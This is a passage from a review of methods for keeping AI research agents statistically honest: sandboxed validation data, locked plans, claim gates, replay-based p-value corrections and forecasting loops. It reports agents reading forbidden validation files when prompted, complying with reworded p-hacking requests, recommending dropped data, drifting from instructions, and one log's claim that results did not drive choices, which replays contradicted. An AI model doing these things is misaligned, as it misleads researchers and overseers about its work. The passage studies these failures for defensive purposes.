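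Each hypothesis also gets its own slice of validation data that no earlier decision has relied on, because the model chooses each new hypothesis after seeing how the last one did. The drawback is that with twenty hypotheses, each test has only about a twentieth of the validation data.

The skeleton controls what it passes to the model's function, but that function could still open the validation file using a known or guessed path. The third component prevents this by running the model's code in an isolated Linux environment where the data folder contains only the exploration data. Any helper program the code launches has access to the same folder. Validation runs as a separate step once the classifier is final.

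Sargsyan built and tested the isolation component separately, and the orchestrator (the program that runs the whole loop) does not yet call it in the released system. In the published case studies, only the skeleton kept the model's code away from the validation data.

### What the simulation and the attack showed

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, and repeated the exercise 100 times. The measure was the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported discoveries that are false, with a target of 5%:

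| Method | False discovery rate | Share of real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Every test at 0.05 | 40.9% | 64% |
| LORD | 1.1% | 29% |

With 200 real effects among the 2,000, testing everything at 0.05 would find about 128 of them, along with about 90 false ones. LORD would find about 58 real effects and hardly any false ones. It would miss more than half of the real effects that the naive method finds, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false discovery does.

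The gap between 1% and 41% is better evidence for LORD than for enforcement. Testing 2,000 hypotheses with no correction is a weak comparison, and the simulation supplied valid p-values, so anyone who used LORD correctly from an ordinary library would have got the same result. The argument for building LORD into the harness is that code written by a language model might not call the library, or might not use the result.

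The attack on the isolated environment is better evidence for enforcement itself. Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code under two prompts, both of which gave the exact location of the validation file. One prompt gave ordinary instructions, while the other rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any validation data it could find. Sargsyan ran each program once with the file in place and once in the isolated environment, and recorded every successful attempt to open the file.

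All 99 working programs written under the prompt that told the model to cheat tried to read the file, while none of the 100 written under the ordinary prompt did. Every attempt succeeded when only an instruction protected the data, and every attempt failed when the programs ran in isolation. This shows that isolation stops code that tries to read the file directly, but the 100% rate doesn't measure how often agents would cheat unasked. Sargsyan did not report any program trying to break out of the environment, which would be a harder test. Isolation also cannot hide data that the agent can get elsewhere. The wine dataset comes with a popular Python library, although none of the programs got the data that way.

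### Software that decides what the agent may claim

An agent can follow a plan exactly and still overstate the result. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of two systems for brain-imaging research that extend enforcement to the conclusions. The model turns a question into a structured plan that names the outcome, the groups, the expected direction, the variables to adjust for, the datasets and the number of tests. The system hashes the plan before reading any outcome data. Fixed code then runs the analysis. The model only writes up the numbers, and another program checks them against the record.

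Five fixed rules, or gates, decide whether the agent may report the finding. They ask whether:

- the result survives correction for every test;
- the plan adjusts for measured differences, such as scanner or site, that vary with the comparison;
- the sample is large enough;
- at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree;
- the result replicates in separate data.

The software corrects for multiple testing using the largest of three counts: the tests declared in the plan, those in the agent's log, and those the code ran. An agent therefore gains nothing by declaring too few tests. The strictest of three reporting standards requires all five gates.

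Wei and colleagues built 150 claims with deliberate flaws and compared their gates with other ways of deciding what to report, including language-model judges. The alternatives accepted between 23% and 38% of the flawed claims, while the gates accepted at most 3%, and none under the strictest standard. Most of the difference came from claims that compared two groups scanned at different sites. The alternatives accepted 79% to 100% of these, even though the language-model judges were given figures showing the link between group and site.

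Each flaw matched something that a gate was designed to detect, so the low rate mainly shows that the gates work as intended. A fairer comparison used 19 claims that the published literature does not support. The strictest standard accepted two of these and a single language-model judge accepted four, which slightly favours the gates because both accepted 41% of the claims that the literature does support.

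The strictest standard also rejected 59% of the literature-supported claims. Of the rejected claims, 87% failed to replicate in the second dataset, so many of the rejections may be right. Others may have occurred because the samples were too small to show a real effect in both datasets.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, Brain Researcher. Before an analysis, the researcher approves a "commitment card" that fixes the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure, and the system seals the card with a hash. Each analysis tool has a machine-readable specification of its inputs, settings and conditions, and a rule checker compares every proposed call with that specification before the tool runs. The model cannot override a block, or declare a run successful if the expected files do not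 exist. Afterwards, a review layer marks each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. The review layer blocked one claim about cultural differences in brain activity because the groups contained six to eight entries each, when the recommended minimum was 17.

Brain Researcher also addresses the complaint that a fixed plan wastes an agent's ability to explore. In one project, the agent searched freely for changes in how an AI model of the brain represents different sounds, and it chose a contrast between speech and tools. The researcher froze a prediction and an analysis before anyone evaluated new recordings, so the search could not use the data that later tested the agent's idea. In three new sets of 48 sounds, 11 of 12 comparisons went in the predicted direction. A further test on four unused sound collections was inconclusive.

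Wei and colleagues also allow revisions, provided the system counts them. When a claim fails, the model can propose new analyses that keep the original question and datasets, but each one makes the standard stricter for the rest. They ran this process on the deliberately flawed claims, and none of the 10,716 candidates passed.

### Who controls the harness

These mechanisms constrain the agent, but they constrain its user only if the user cannot change the harness or take the data elsewhere. A researcher who owns the computer can search the data outside the harness first and then produce a log of one flawless confirmatory run. The log would be accurate but would omit the earlier search.

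The analysis in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) stops if any locked script differs from its recorded hash. The paper acknowledges, however, that the time of the freeze, 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, is recorded only in the project's own private repository, with no independent timestamp. Readers can use the hash to check that they have the right plan, but they can't independently verify when it was frozen.

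The agent may also have too much control. In the compression project, an agent wrote all the experimental code and the preregistrations. If such an agent can also edit the harness's settings, a lock constrains it little more than an instruction would. The harness needs permissions that the agent lacks. In Sargsyan's isolated environment, the operating system provides them.

Even an honest owner can be wrong about what the harness does. Earlier versions of the compression report described the unconnected hook as a gate on certain paper-writing commands, but the hook's code had never matched those commands. When a server fault caused Chen and colleagues' system to hand an analysis to a general-purpose coding agent, the agent introduced a scoring error that the review layer missed. A harness therefore has to cover backup routes as well as the usual one.

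Enforcing the plan in software is most useful to a user who wants protection from their own agent. It helps a sceptical reader only if someone with no stake in the result controls the harness or the data.

### When the plan itself is bad

A harness will enforce a bad plan as strictly as a good one. Sargsyan's original harness used a common form of t-test that treats overlapping portions of the data as independent. When there was no real difference, that test reported one 37% of the time instead of 5%. On the wine data, it gave three of the five ideas p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass even LORD's thresholds. The error budget worked correctly, but the p-values it was applied to were meaningless. The replacement test had the correct error rate and found none of the five ideas significant.

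Sargsyan has since used a computer to check a proof of LORD's guarantee, which depends on the software meeting four conditions. Code structure or further proofs establish three of them. The fourth, that the tests are valid, remains an assumption supported by experiment. The system also does not stop a model from choosing a weak classifier as the baseline, which would make almost any change look like progress.

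Locked code can also contain mistakes. Otterson's harness cut off replies from one company's model at 16,000 tokens and scored the truncated replies as failures, but set no such limit for the other company's model. The study found a very large difference between the two models, with p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶. None of the automatic checks caught the fault. It was found only when an adversarial review of the finished analysis examined why those replies had failed. After the fault was fixed and one program was excluded because Otterson could not get a valid rerun for it, the p-value was 0.0625.

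Ding and Feng found that their locked code fed settings to a prediction tool in the wrong order, which roughly doubled the tool's error midway through a crop. They fixed the code, created a new lock and reran everything affected, including all 192 of the optimiser's simulated years. The optimiser's average score rose from 31.10 to 33.62 euros per square metre. It had significantly beaten two of the three language models before the correction, and it beat all three afterwards. A harness that forbade every change would have left the error in the results. Because Ding and Feng kept the old lock and published both sets of results, readers can see what the correction changed.

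A plan can also be poor without containing an error. A later study in the compression project examined how attention patterns change as language models grow. Of three possible measures, its plan locked in the one that turned out to vary least with model size, and the confirmatory result was ambiguous. A curve fitted afterwards described the data better, but under the project's rules it counts only as exploratory. The lock worked as intended, but the study was less informative than it could have been.

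Software can catch some bad plans, if someone has foreseen the mistake. Wei and colleagues' system rejected a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, because the plan had not adjusted for the version of the image-processing software, which varied with participants' age. The model then adjusted for software version, and the revised claim held up on previously unused data.

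Nobody had foreseen the scoring error in Brain Researcher. The backup agent counted any significant result as support for a hypothesis, even when the effect went in the wrong direction, so support looked almost universal. A person noticed the error while reading the code and outputs. With correct scoring, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. Chen and colleagues then added an automatic check on direction and a warning whenever the system falls back on a general-purpose agent. In a later set of 60 test cases, the review layer accepted none of the 16 invalid ones. With so few invalid cases, the true rate of wrongly accepted claims could still be as high as 19%. The cases were also standard scenarios assembled after the new check was in place.

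## The case for free search with correction afterwards

Registration and software locks both require someone to choose the analysis before seeing the data, when they know least about what it contains. The compression project locked in the least useful of three measures because nobody could yet tell which was best. An agent that opens the files first might find that half the employers in the data never reported part-time staff, and pick an outcome that avoids the gap. Gunsilius and colleagues want to keep this flexibility and correct the p-value afterwards.

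Their method relies on an agent's ability to start again with no memory of the first dataset. Gelman and Loken suspect that a human researcher would have run a different test on different data, but nobody can check this, because a person can't forget the data they have already seen. A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless its harness saves notes, so anyone can start a fresh copy with the same prompt, give it different data and see which analysis it picks.

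### Why selection spoils a p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues treat the agent as a random selection rule, Q = A_r(D, Ξ), where D is the data, r is the prompt plus any codebooks and instructions, Ξ is the randomness in the model's output, and Q is the analysis the agent reports. An analysis means a statistical model and a null hypothesis, including the choice of which records to keep and how to define the outcome. The method doesn't require knowing how the agent searches.

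The usual 5% limit on false positives applies to a test fixed in advance. If an agent chooses which analysis to report after seeing the data, readers need to know how often p would be 0.05 or less when the null hypothesis is true, counting only the datasets that would have led the agent to report that analysis.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses between two analyses. It reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second. So it reports the first 99% of the time when p = 0.01 and 10% of the time when p = 0.9. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports the first analysis half the time overall. Among those reports, the share with a p-value of u or less is 2u − u². At u = 0.05, this share is 9.75%, almost double the intended 5%, even though the agent sometimes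 reports the less favourable result.

The same formula supplies the correction. Replacing p with 2p − p² turns a reported 0.04 into 0.0784, and the corrected values fall below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. The general version is:

corrected p = p × λ

λ = (probability that the agent selects this analysis when its p-value is this small or smaller) ÷ (probability that the agent selects it at all)

Gunsilius and colleagues call λ the selection multiplier. If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the p-value, λ is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. In the example, the agent selects the first analysis 98% of the time when p is 0.04 or less and 50% of the time overall, so λ is 0.98 / 0.50 = 1.96.

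### Replaying the agent

For a real agent λ is unknown, so the researcher has to estimate it:

1. The agent finishes its work, describes its model and null hypothesis, and saves a program that runs only the chosen test.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the saved program on each, which costs almost nothing.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into those where the p-value is no larger than the original one (the tail) and the rest (the body).
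4. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt and one subsample. It does its own analysis and commits to a description of it. Only then does it see the original description and judge whether the two match.
5. After many such replays, the researcher works out how often the copies chose the original analysis in the tail (a₁) and in the body (a₀).

If u is the original p-value, then:

corrected p = u·a₁ ÷ (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

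Suppose the agent reported p = 0.02, and its copies chose the same analysis in 60 of 100 tail replays but only 20 of 100 body replays. The corrected p-value is 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.196), or 0.058, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value rises because the agent was about 2.9 times as likely to choose this analysis when it looked this good as it was overall.

The subsamples must look like real datasets, because an agent may react to anything odd in its files. Gunsilius and colleagues never draw the same record twice, and they edit the codebook to match the smaller sample. In early trials, the agents had noticed that the codebook didn't match the sample and spent part of their time trying to explain why.

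The subsamples also have to be small, because a large one would share whatever feature of the full dataset led the agent to choose its analysis. The paper proves that this distorts the probability of selecting the analysis by at most √((m/2n)·ln(1/ρ)), where m is the size of the subsample, n is the size of the full dataset and ρ is the probability that the agent selects the analysis on a full-sized dataset. This bound goes to zero as m/n does, but it is loose at practical sizes. For a subsample of one tenth and an analysis that the agent picks half the time, it allows an error of up to 19 percentage points. The practical case for the method therefore rests mainly on simulations.

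### Tests on data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the correction on a simple program instead of an agent, so that they could calculate the exact answer. The program tested six unrelated outcomes and reported the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. With 100 replays in the tail and 100 in the body, the correction led to the same conclusion as the exact answer in 98% of 400 datasets.

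Gunsilius and colleagues then asked real agents to analyse a simulated trial of an employment programme. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and the programme had no effect on any outcome. The prompt asked for "one compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged the agent to explore. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 98% of datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. They tried the correction only on GPT-6-Luna, the worst of the four. They also gave GPT-6-Luna data from three published experiments, with the treatment labels shuffled or invented so that any effect it found had to be false.

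| Data with no real effects | Significant before correction | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes, simple program | 22% | 4.2% |
| Simulated trial, GPT-6-Luna (99 datasets) | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Three real studies, GPT-6-Luna (102 datasets) | 97.1% | 5.9% |

In the simulated trial, GPT-6-Luna's copies chose the original analysis in 10% of tail replays and 0.3% of body replays. At the median λ of 19, a p-value had to be below about 0.0026 before correction to remain significant. In 19 of the 99 datasets, no copy chose the original analysis, so the procedure had nothing to estimate from and counted the result as not significant. This cautious rule accounts for some of the low false-positive rate, but it would also discard a real finding.

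With correction, the agent does miss some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test of employment fixed in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, while the corrected agent had a significant result in only 49.5%. For an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99% and 88%.

The fixed test had an advantage because it used an outcome that the programme had changed. Only 4 of the 18 measured outcomes responded to the programme, and a researcher who registered one of the other 14 would have missed the effect. Even with the smaller effect, GPT-6-Luna chose an outcome that the programme had changed in 87 of 99 datasets. Free search is therefore worthwhile when nobody knows where the effect will be, but if there is an obvious outcome to test, fixing it in advance takes less work and is more sensitive.

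These corrections also require computing. Most took 240 replays for a single finding, and the most thorough took 640. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its program took to run.

### Immigration and the minimum wage

Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the method to two real questions. For one, they gave GPT-6-Luna survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries and a request from an imaginary pro-immigration think tank for the most compelling finding on whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state. The agent ran the same regression on six welfare questions and chose the one about support for unemployed people, because "it has the clearest negative estimate". On that question, support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale when a country's immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.0123).

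The agent wrote in its log that the other five regressions were a check on breadth and that results were not driving its decisions, but the replays contradict this. Its copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 tail replays and 32 of 500 body replays, so λ was 2.42. The corrected p-value was 0.030, still significant after allowing for the limited number of replays.

The other question used a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. GPT-6-Luna found that the increase added about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025). With λ at 1.72, the corrected p-value was 0.043, but its upper confidence limit was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed the test.

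Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a λ of 1.00 on the same restaurant data. It usually did not lead with the most significant result, and its copies chose the same analysis about 90% of the time, whatever the p-value. Yet the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials. Researchers therefore can't estimate λ for an agent once and reuse it on other tasks.

An agent can also try to correct its own result by counting the tests it ran. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 versions and applied a Holm correction, a refinement of Bonferroni, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But the count also depends on the data, and it ranged from 12 to 1,252 across 200 shuffled copies of the dataset. It also leaves out analyses that the agent would have run on other data. Replaying the agent gave a corrected p-value of 0.053. This correction was much less severe because the agent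 fairly often chose the original analysis even when its result looked unimpressive.

In another check on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna was given an explicit rule for choosing which of 108 regressions to report. When the rule was to report one named regression whatever its result, every copy did so and λ was 1. A second rule was to report that regression only if it was negative and significant, and otherwise the most negative alternative. Under this rule, λ was 14.3 and the p-value rose from 0.026 to 0.366, close to the exact answer of 0.350.

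### What the correction assumes

The researcher must choose the prompt independently of the data. If someone rewords the request after a disappointing answer, or launches ten runs and submits the best, replaying the final prompt measures the agent's selection but not the person's.

The agent must also accurately describe the test its program runs, and its copies must recognise a match. Gunsilius and colleagues named this assumption "Trust your agent". For the restaurant data, they had a stronger model judge the matches, which helps with honest mistakes. This check would not catch an agent that described one analysis and ran another, because the stronger model compared only the descriptions.

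Selection behaviour has to be stable, meaning that λ is about the same for small and large samples. It may not be, because a pattern that is obvious among 2,000 participants may be invisible among 200, and an agent that reacts to it in the full data may ignore it in the replays. The estimated λ would then be too small, and running more replays would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error. The two applications used subsamples of more than a third of the data, which makes patterns easier to detect but weakens the protection that small subsamples give.

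Finally, the agent has to choose the analysis often enough for it to recur in replays. A request to "find me something interesting" may produce a result that no replay repeats. This weakens the argument for flexibility, because the correction is most reliable when the prompt leaves the agent fewer choices.

The records must also be independent of one another, or fall into independent groups such as countries, which excludes time series and most spatial data. The exact model must remain available, because once a company retires it, nobody can replay the agent to check a published correction.

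### Fixing the score and leaving the method open

Forecasting offers a simpler way to test what a free search has found, because new data keep arriving. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, fixes how the agent's work will be scored but lets it write whatever method it likes. The setup consists of four files:

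- written instructions, which state the goal, the rules and the number of attempts;
- a script containing the method, the only program that the agent may edit;
- an evaluator, which runs the script on fixed data and returns a single score;
- a log of every attempt, including failures.

The agent edits the script, runs the evaluator and logs the score. It keeps the change if the score improved and otherwise reverts it. The evaluator gives the script only data from before each forecast date. Shin compares fixing the design while leaving the method editable to a pre-analysis plan, with an automatic record of the search added. Changes to forbidden files can be detected afterwards, but the software does not prevent them.

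Shin tried this on forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. Averaging the forecasts of 23 professionals is notoriously hard to improve on. An earlier study had proposed a method that drops some forecasters and averages the rest, but its authors could find good settings only with hindsight. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, had to find a way of choosing the settings in real time. Three separate searches made 661 attempts in total, scored on forecasts for 2000 to 2016. Only after they had finished did Shin assemble the data for 2017 to 2025 and score each final method on them once. The table gives the typical forecast error relative to the simple average, so lower is better:

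| Search | Attempts | 2000–2016 (used in the search) | 2017–2025 (holdout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods looked good on the data they had been tuned to, but only two beat the simple average on the holdout. Those two also beat the best methods from the earlier study, which scored 0.974. But the holdout had only 36 quarters, and neither improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.13). When Shin rebuilt the dataset from newer official figures, the third method's score changed from 1.089 to 0.962. The holdout clearly showed how much the search had inflated the gains, but it was too small to establish which methods work.

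The log also recorded how the agent drifted from its instructions, which prohibited combining the proposed method with others but also called for "more radical approaches" if the agent ran out of ideas. The second search abandoned the method altogether. It ranked forecasters by recent accuracy, took the median of the best and adjusted for the latest error. The third search stayed closest to the assignment but also ended up blending in another technique. No software could have blocked this drift, because the evaluator can score any script that runs but cannot determine whether the script still counts as the assigned method. The drift did not imply overfitting, since the search that strayed furthest did best on the holdout.

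Shin cautions that even if the holdout is not in the agent's folder, the model may have memorized it, because its training data could cover the same years. He also says the procedure does not replace a formal p-value correction. If the score were a p-value, the loop would automate p-hacking.

### Attacking the result and recording the choices

Most research questions have no future data to wait for. For these, *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes a "falsification-first" standard, under which every claim from observational data should come with a serious attempt to refute it. The paper reasons that if agents make findings easy to produce, they also make them easy to challenge. Journals would require a package that reruns the analysis, and reviewers could use their own agents to challenge it.

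To show the need for this, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals, and required both to make defensible choices. The agent told to link higher vitamin D to less depression found that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The agent told to find no link found none (p = 0.855).

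This small demonstration also shows a weakness in the proposal. The second agent looked for a reasonable analysis in which the effect disappears, as a hostile reviewer's agent would, and found one. With enough analyses to choose from, an agent could probably do the same to many true findings. Attempts to refute a finding therefore need rules about which checks count and how many failures are enough to reject it, just as searches for positive results do.

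Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, as a system that has such rules. It has an agent design a series of tests that could refute a hypothesis, then converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that researchers can combine across tests while controlling the overall false-positive rate. But POPPER works only with existing databases, and Fa and Culjak argue that reanalysis can't settle most empirical questions. They would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until someone runs an experiment.

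Others propose only better records. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, published in PLOS Biology, Trattner (2026) observes that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record as they work so that others can check those choices, including the choice of what to study. *Disclosure is not documentation* draws a similar distinction and proposes that researchers record the task, the model, the type of prompt and how a person checked the output.

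Software can keep part of such a record. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes TRACE, a tool that runs alongside an AI system and logs who proposed each methodological decision, whether anyone had asked for the suggestion, and whether the researcher accepted, revised or rejected it. Five research projects at UC Berkeley have used it.

A record like this would help with the replay correction's weakest point, the assumption that nobody adjusted the prompt after seeing results. It can't replace the correction, because it covers only the data that the agent saw.

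### Does it matter when a hypothesis was formed?

Some methodologists reject the assumption, shared by all these proposals, that choosing a hypothesis or analysis after seeing the data weakens the evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it with general relativity, yet physicists still count the anomaly as strong support for the theory. On this view, how well data support a hypothesis depends on the content of the data and the hypothesis, not on when someone thought of the hypothesis.

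Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that psychology's real problem is weak theories, which don't imply any particular result. Registering a prediction that the theory doesn't imply, they argue, won't make its success informative. If the theory does imply the prediction, anyone can check the reasoning at any time, so registration adds nothing.

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) argues that no statistical theorem forbids using the same data twice. An inference can remain valid if the calculation accounts for the earlier use, and a preregistered test can be invalid if its model is wrong. Two cases from AI research fit this argument. The replay correction is a calculation of the kind the paper describes, and Sargsyan's original t-test gave false positives 37% of the time even though it was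 locked in advance.

Rubin (2020), in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, argues that readers don't need a study's history if they have its reasoning, data and code, and can see whether the conclusion holds under other analyses. In later work he also argues that running other tests doesn't raise the error rate of the one reported. The agent that compared teenagers and adults, for example, reported whichever group showed the larger change. If the wage rise affected nobody, a test on teenagers gives a false positive 5% of the time, whether or not the agent also tests adults. Only the broader claim that some group was affected needs a correction.

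Both figures for that agent are correct. Tests on teenagers mislead 5% of the time among all those anyone might run, and 9.75% of the time among those this agent reports. The disagreement is about which figure matters. For a reader who sees only what the agent chose to report, the higher rate seems the right one for judging an agent's paper.

Lakens (2019) gives the best-known defence of preregistration in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*. He builds on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that a false claim would probably fail. In this account, timing doesn't itself make a test severe, so a researcher can run a severe test without registering it or register a weak one. Registration lets other people see how much freedom the researcher had, and so judge how severe the test was. This answers most of the criticism from Szollosi, Devezer and their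 colleagues, because they show that registration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good evidence, and Lakens doesn't claim that it is either.

Rubin's alternative is harder to dismiss, but it works less well for agents than for people. Readers would have to judge the reasons given for an analysis, and an agent can produce good reasons for almost anything. AI reviewers judged 99.5% of GPT-6-Luna's replays on the restaurant data to be methodologically sound, even though the agent was clearly selecting on the results. A reader of any one of these analyses would have found nothing wrong with it. Rubin's request for alternative analyses would help more, and agents could supply them with little effort, but someone would still have to choose which ones to include.

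### Combining correction with commitment

The replay correction is valid only if the researcher fixed the prompt without regard to the data. The obvious way to show this is to register the prompt. The plan could be short, since it needs no hypothesis. It would contain the prompt and supporting files, the exact model and harness settings, a hash of the dataset, the size of the subsamples, the number of replays and the rule for what counts as a match. The agent could then search as freely as the prompt allowed. The harness would also have to log every run, because otherwise the user could launch the registered prompt ten times and report only one of the runs.

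Replays could also test how much freedom a conventional plan leaves the agent. Gunsilius and colleagues allow for prompts ranging from a complete preregistration to an open-ended request. If a plan fixes the analysis, every copy of the agent should choose the same analysis and λ should be 1, as it was for the named regression. A λ of 3 would show that the plan's wording still let the agent choose among results.

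When there is enough data, the simplest approach is to let the agent search freely and then run a single test on a holdout. This requires no assumptions about how the agent behaves, but it leaves less data for the search. Replay uses the whole sample for the estimate, but it requires more computing and misses some effects. Neither method works well with a dataset as small as 46 countries, because a holdout would be tiny and replay's subsamples would have to include a large share of the original data to be usable.

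A single paper could also use both approaches. The researcher would register the main hypothesis and test it exactly as planned, then let the agent explore and report its findings with replay-corrected p-values. Currently, such findings are just labeled "exploratory", and readers have to guess how much to discount them. Reporting λ would give readers an estimate of that discount.

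## Do agents search for favourable results, and do they follow stated plans?

Each of the three positions assumes something different about agents. Registration works best if agents look for favourable results only when told to, and keep to the plans they write. If they search unprompted or drift from their plans, software has to enforce the plan or someone has to correct for the search afterwards. The false-positive rates of 54% to 98% that Gunsilius and colleagues found all came from asking agents for a compelling finding, but other experiments varied the request.

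### How the wording of a request changes the analysis

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, ran 640 analysis sessions on four published papers that had reported null results. One coding agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 and the other GPT-5.2 Codex. According to *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for testing whether agents p-hack, both agents refused an outright request for significant results and called it misconduct. When the same request was worded as ordinary statistical practice, both complied and wrote code that ran many combinations of methods and ranked them by significance.

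Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) report in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that less pointed instructions, either neutral or hinting at a direction, produced only modest shifts in this study and a similar one.

An agent's refusals are therefore a poor substitute for a plan, because they depend on how the user phrases the request, not on the analysis the agent then runs. According to the package's documentation, refusing the reworded request would also be wrong, and the agent should instead find the most favourable estimate, label it as the best of a search, and report the whole search. Even a short search can produce a false positive. On simulated data with no effect, a program that started from a preregistered analysis and changed one choice at a time reached p < 0.05 in 64% of datasets, after trying about 25 analyses.

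Ordinary users also make such requests. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that Meta's staff use for A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. The model chooses which procedures to run, and fixed code calculates every number. But in "a number of sessions", the assistant still recommended p-hacking, such as dropping days with unfavourable readings. One user asked whether any seven-day period was significant (a four-week test contains 22 of them). Another asked for a valid reason to remove a date that was preventing a significant result.

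Daley and colleagues do not report how often this happened. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after the results were known, and tests extended after someone had looked at the results. Daley and colleagues also want product launch decisions to rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test begins, which is preregistration without a public registry.

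Better models may not solve the problem. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) finds that the models most accurate under neutral conditions are often the most easily swayed by pressure towards a particular conclusion. It suggests that the same skills may explain both, since a model that can identify several ways to analyse the data and infer which result the user wants is better able to produce it.

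### The same estimates, opposite verdicts

An agent can also reverse its conclusion while leaving its estimates almost unchanged. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The agents used international survey data that 73 human teams had analysed for an earlier study. Each agent did 20 runs under each of three prompts. One was neutral, one gave the agent an anti-immigration belief, and a "confirmatory" prompt told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

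| Agent and prompt | Estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts | Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The confirmatory prompt made little difference to Codex. It also barely changed Claude Code's estimates, but judged by Claude Code's conclusions alone, it worked almost perfectly.

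This can happen because a run produces many estimates, an average of 53 for Claude Code under the neutral prompt, and the agent needs a decision rule to turn them into one answer. A typical rule was that the hypothesis is supported if at least four of six outcomes show a negative effect with p < 0.05. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule and 10 of its conclusions quoted one. Under the confirmatory prompt, 8 plans contained a rule and 2 conclusions quoted one. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the agent mostly avoided stating a rule and seldom weakened one.

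Leaving the rule out of the plan can't fully explain the difference, however. Only three fewer plans had a rule under the confirmatory prompt than under the neutral one, but sixteen more runs found support. Under the confirmatory prompt, 12 plans had no rule, so at least 6 of the 18 supportive verdicts came from the 8 runs whose plans had one. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule found support. Either the agent wrote easier rules when it knew which answer the user wanted, or it didn't apply the rules it wrote. In one run, the agent's main analysis called for a test on a combined index of the outcomes. That test was not significant, so the agent chose a looser count of estimates instead.

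A plan therefore has to freeze the decision rule as well as the statistical model. For this question, the rule might count the hypothesis as supported only if the immigrant share of the population has a negative effect on the combined index with p < 0.05, whatever the other estimates are. Fixed code should then apply the rule, because an agent that interprets its own rule can still choose the answer. Someone should also check that the rule is strict enough. Under the confirmatory prompt, 5 of Codex's 20 runs, up from 1, counted a significant result on either of two immigration measures as support. Freezing such a rule would still leave the hypothesis an extra chance of being supported.

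The evidence for this comes from one dataset, and only one of the two agents showed the reversal. The prompt also told the agent to select favourable results, so the figure of 18 out of 20 measures how readily Claude Code obeyed, not how often it would select them unasked.

### Agents with prior beliefs

When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents only a belief, supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These increases could easily be due to chance, and the average estimates barely moved. Miao and colleagues also gave agents beliefs and found a much larger effect.

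The experiment covered four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each question had two short personas with opposing beliefs. Every persona came with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result. Twenty agents, each running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, were assigned to each persona. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to the earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models as its finding. This produced 160 findings in all.

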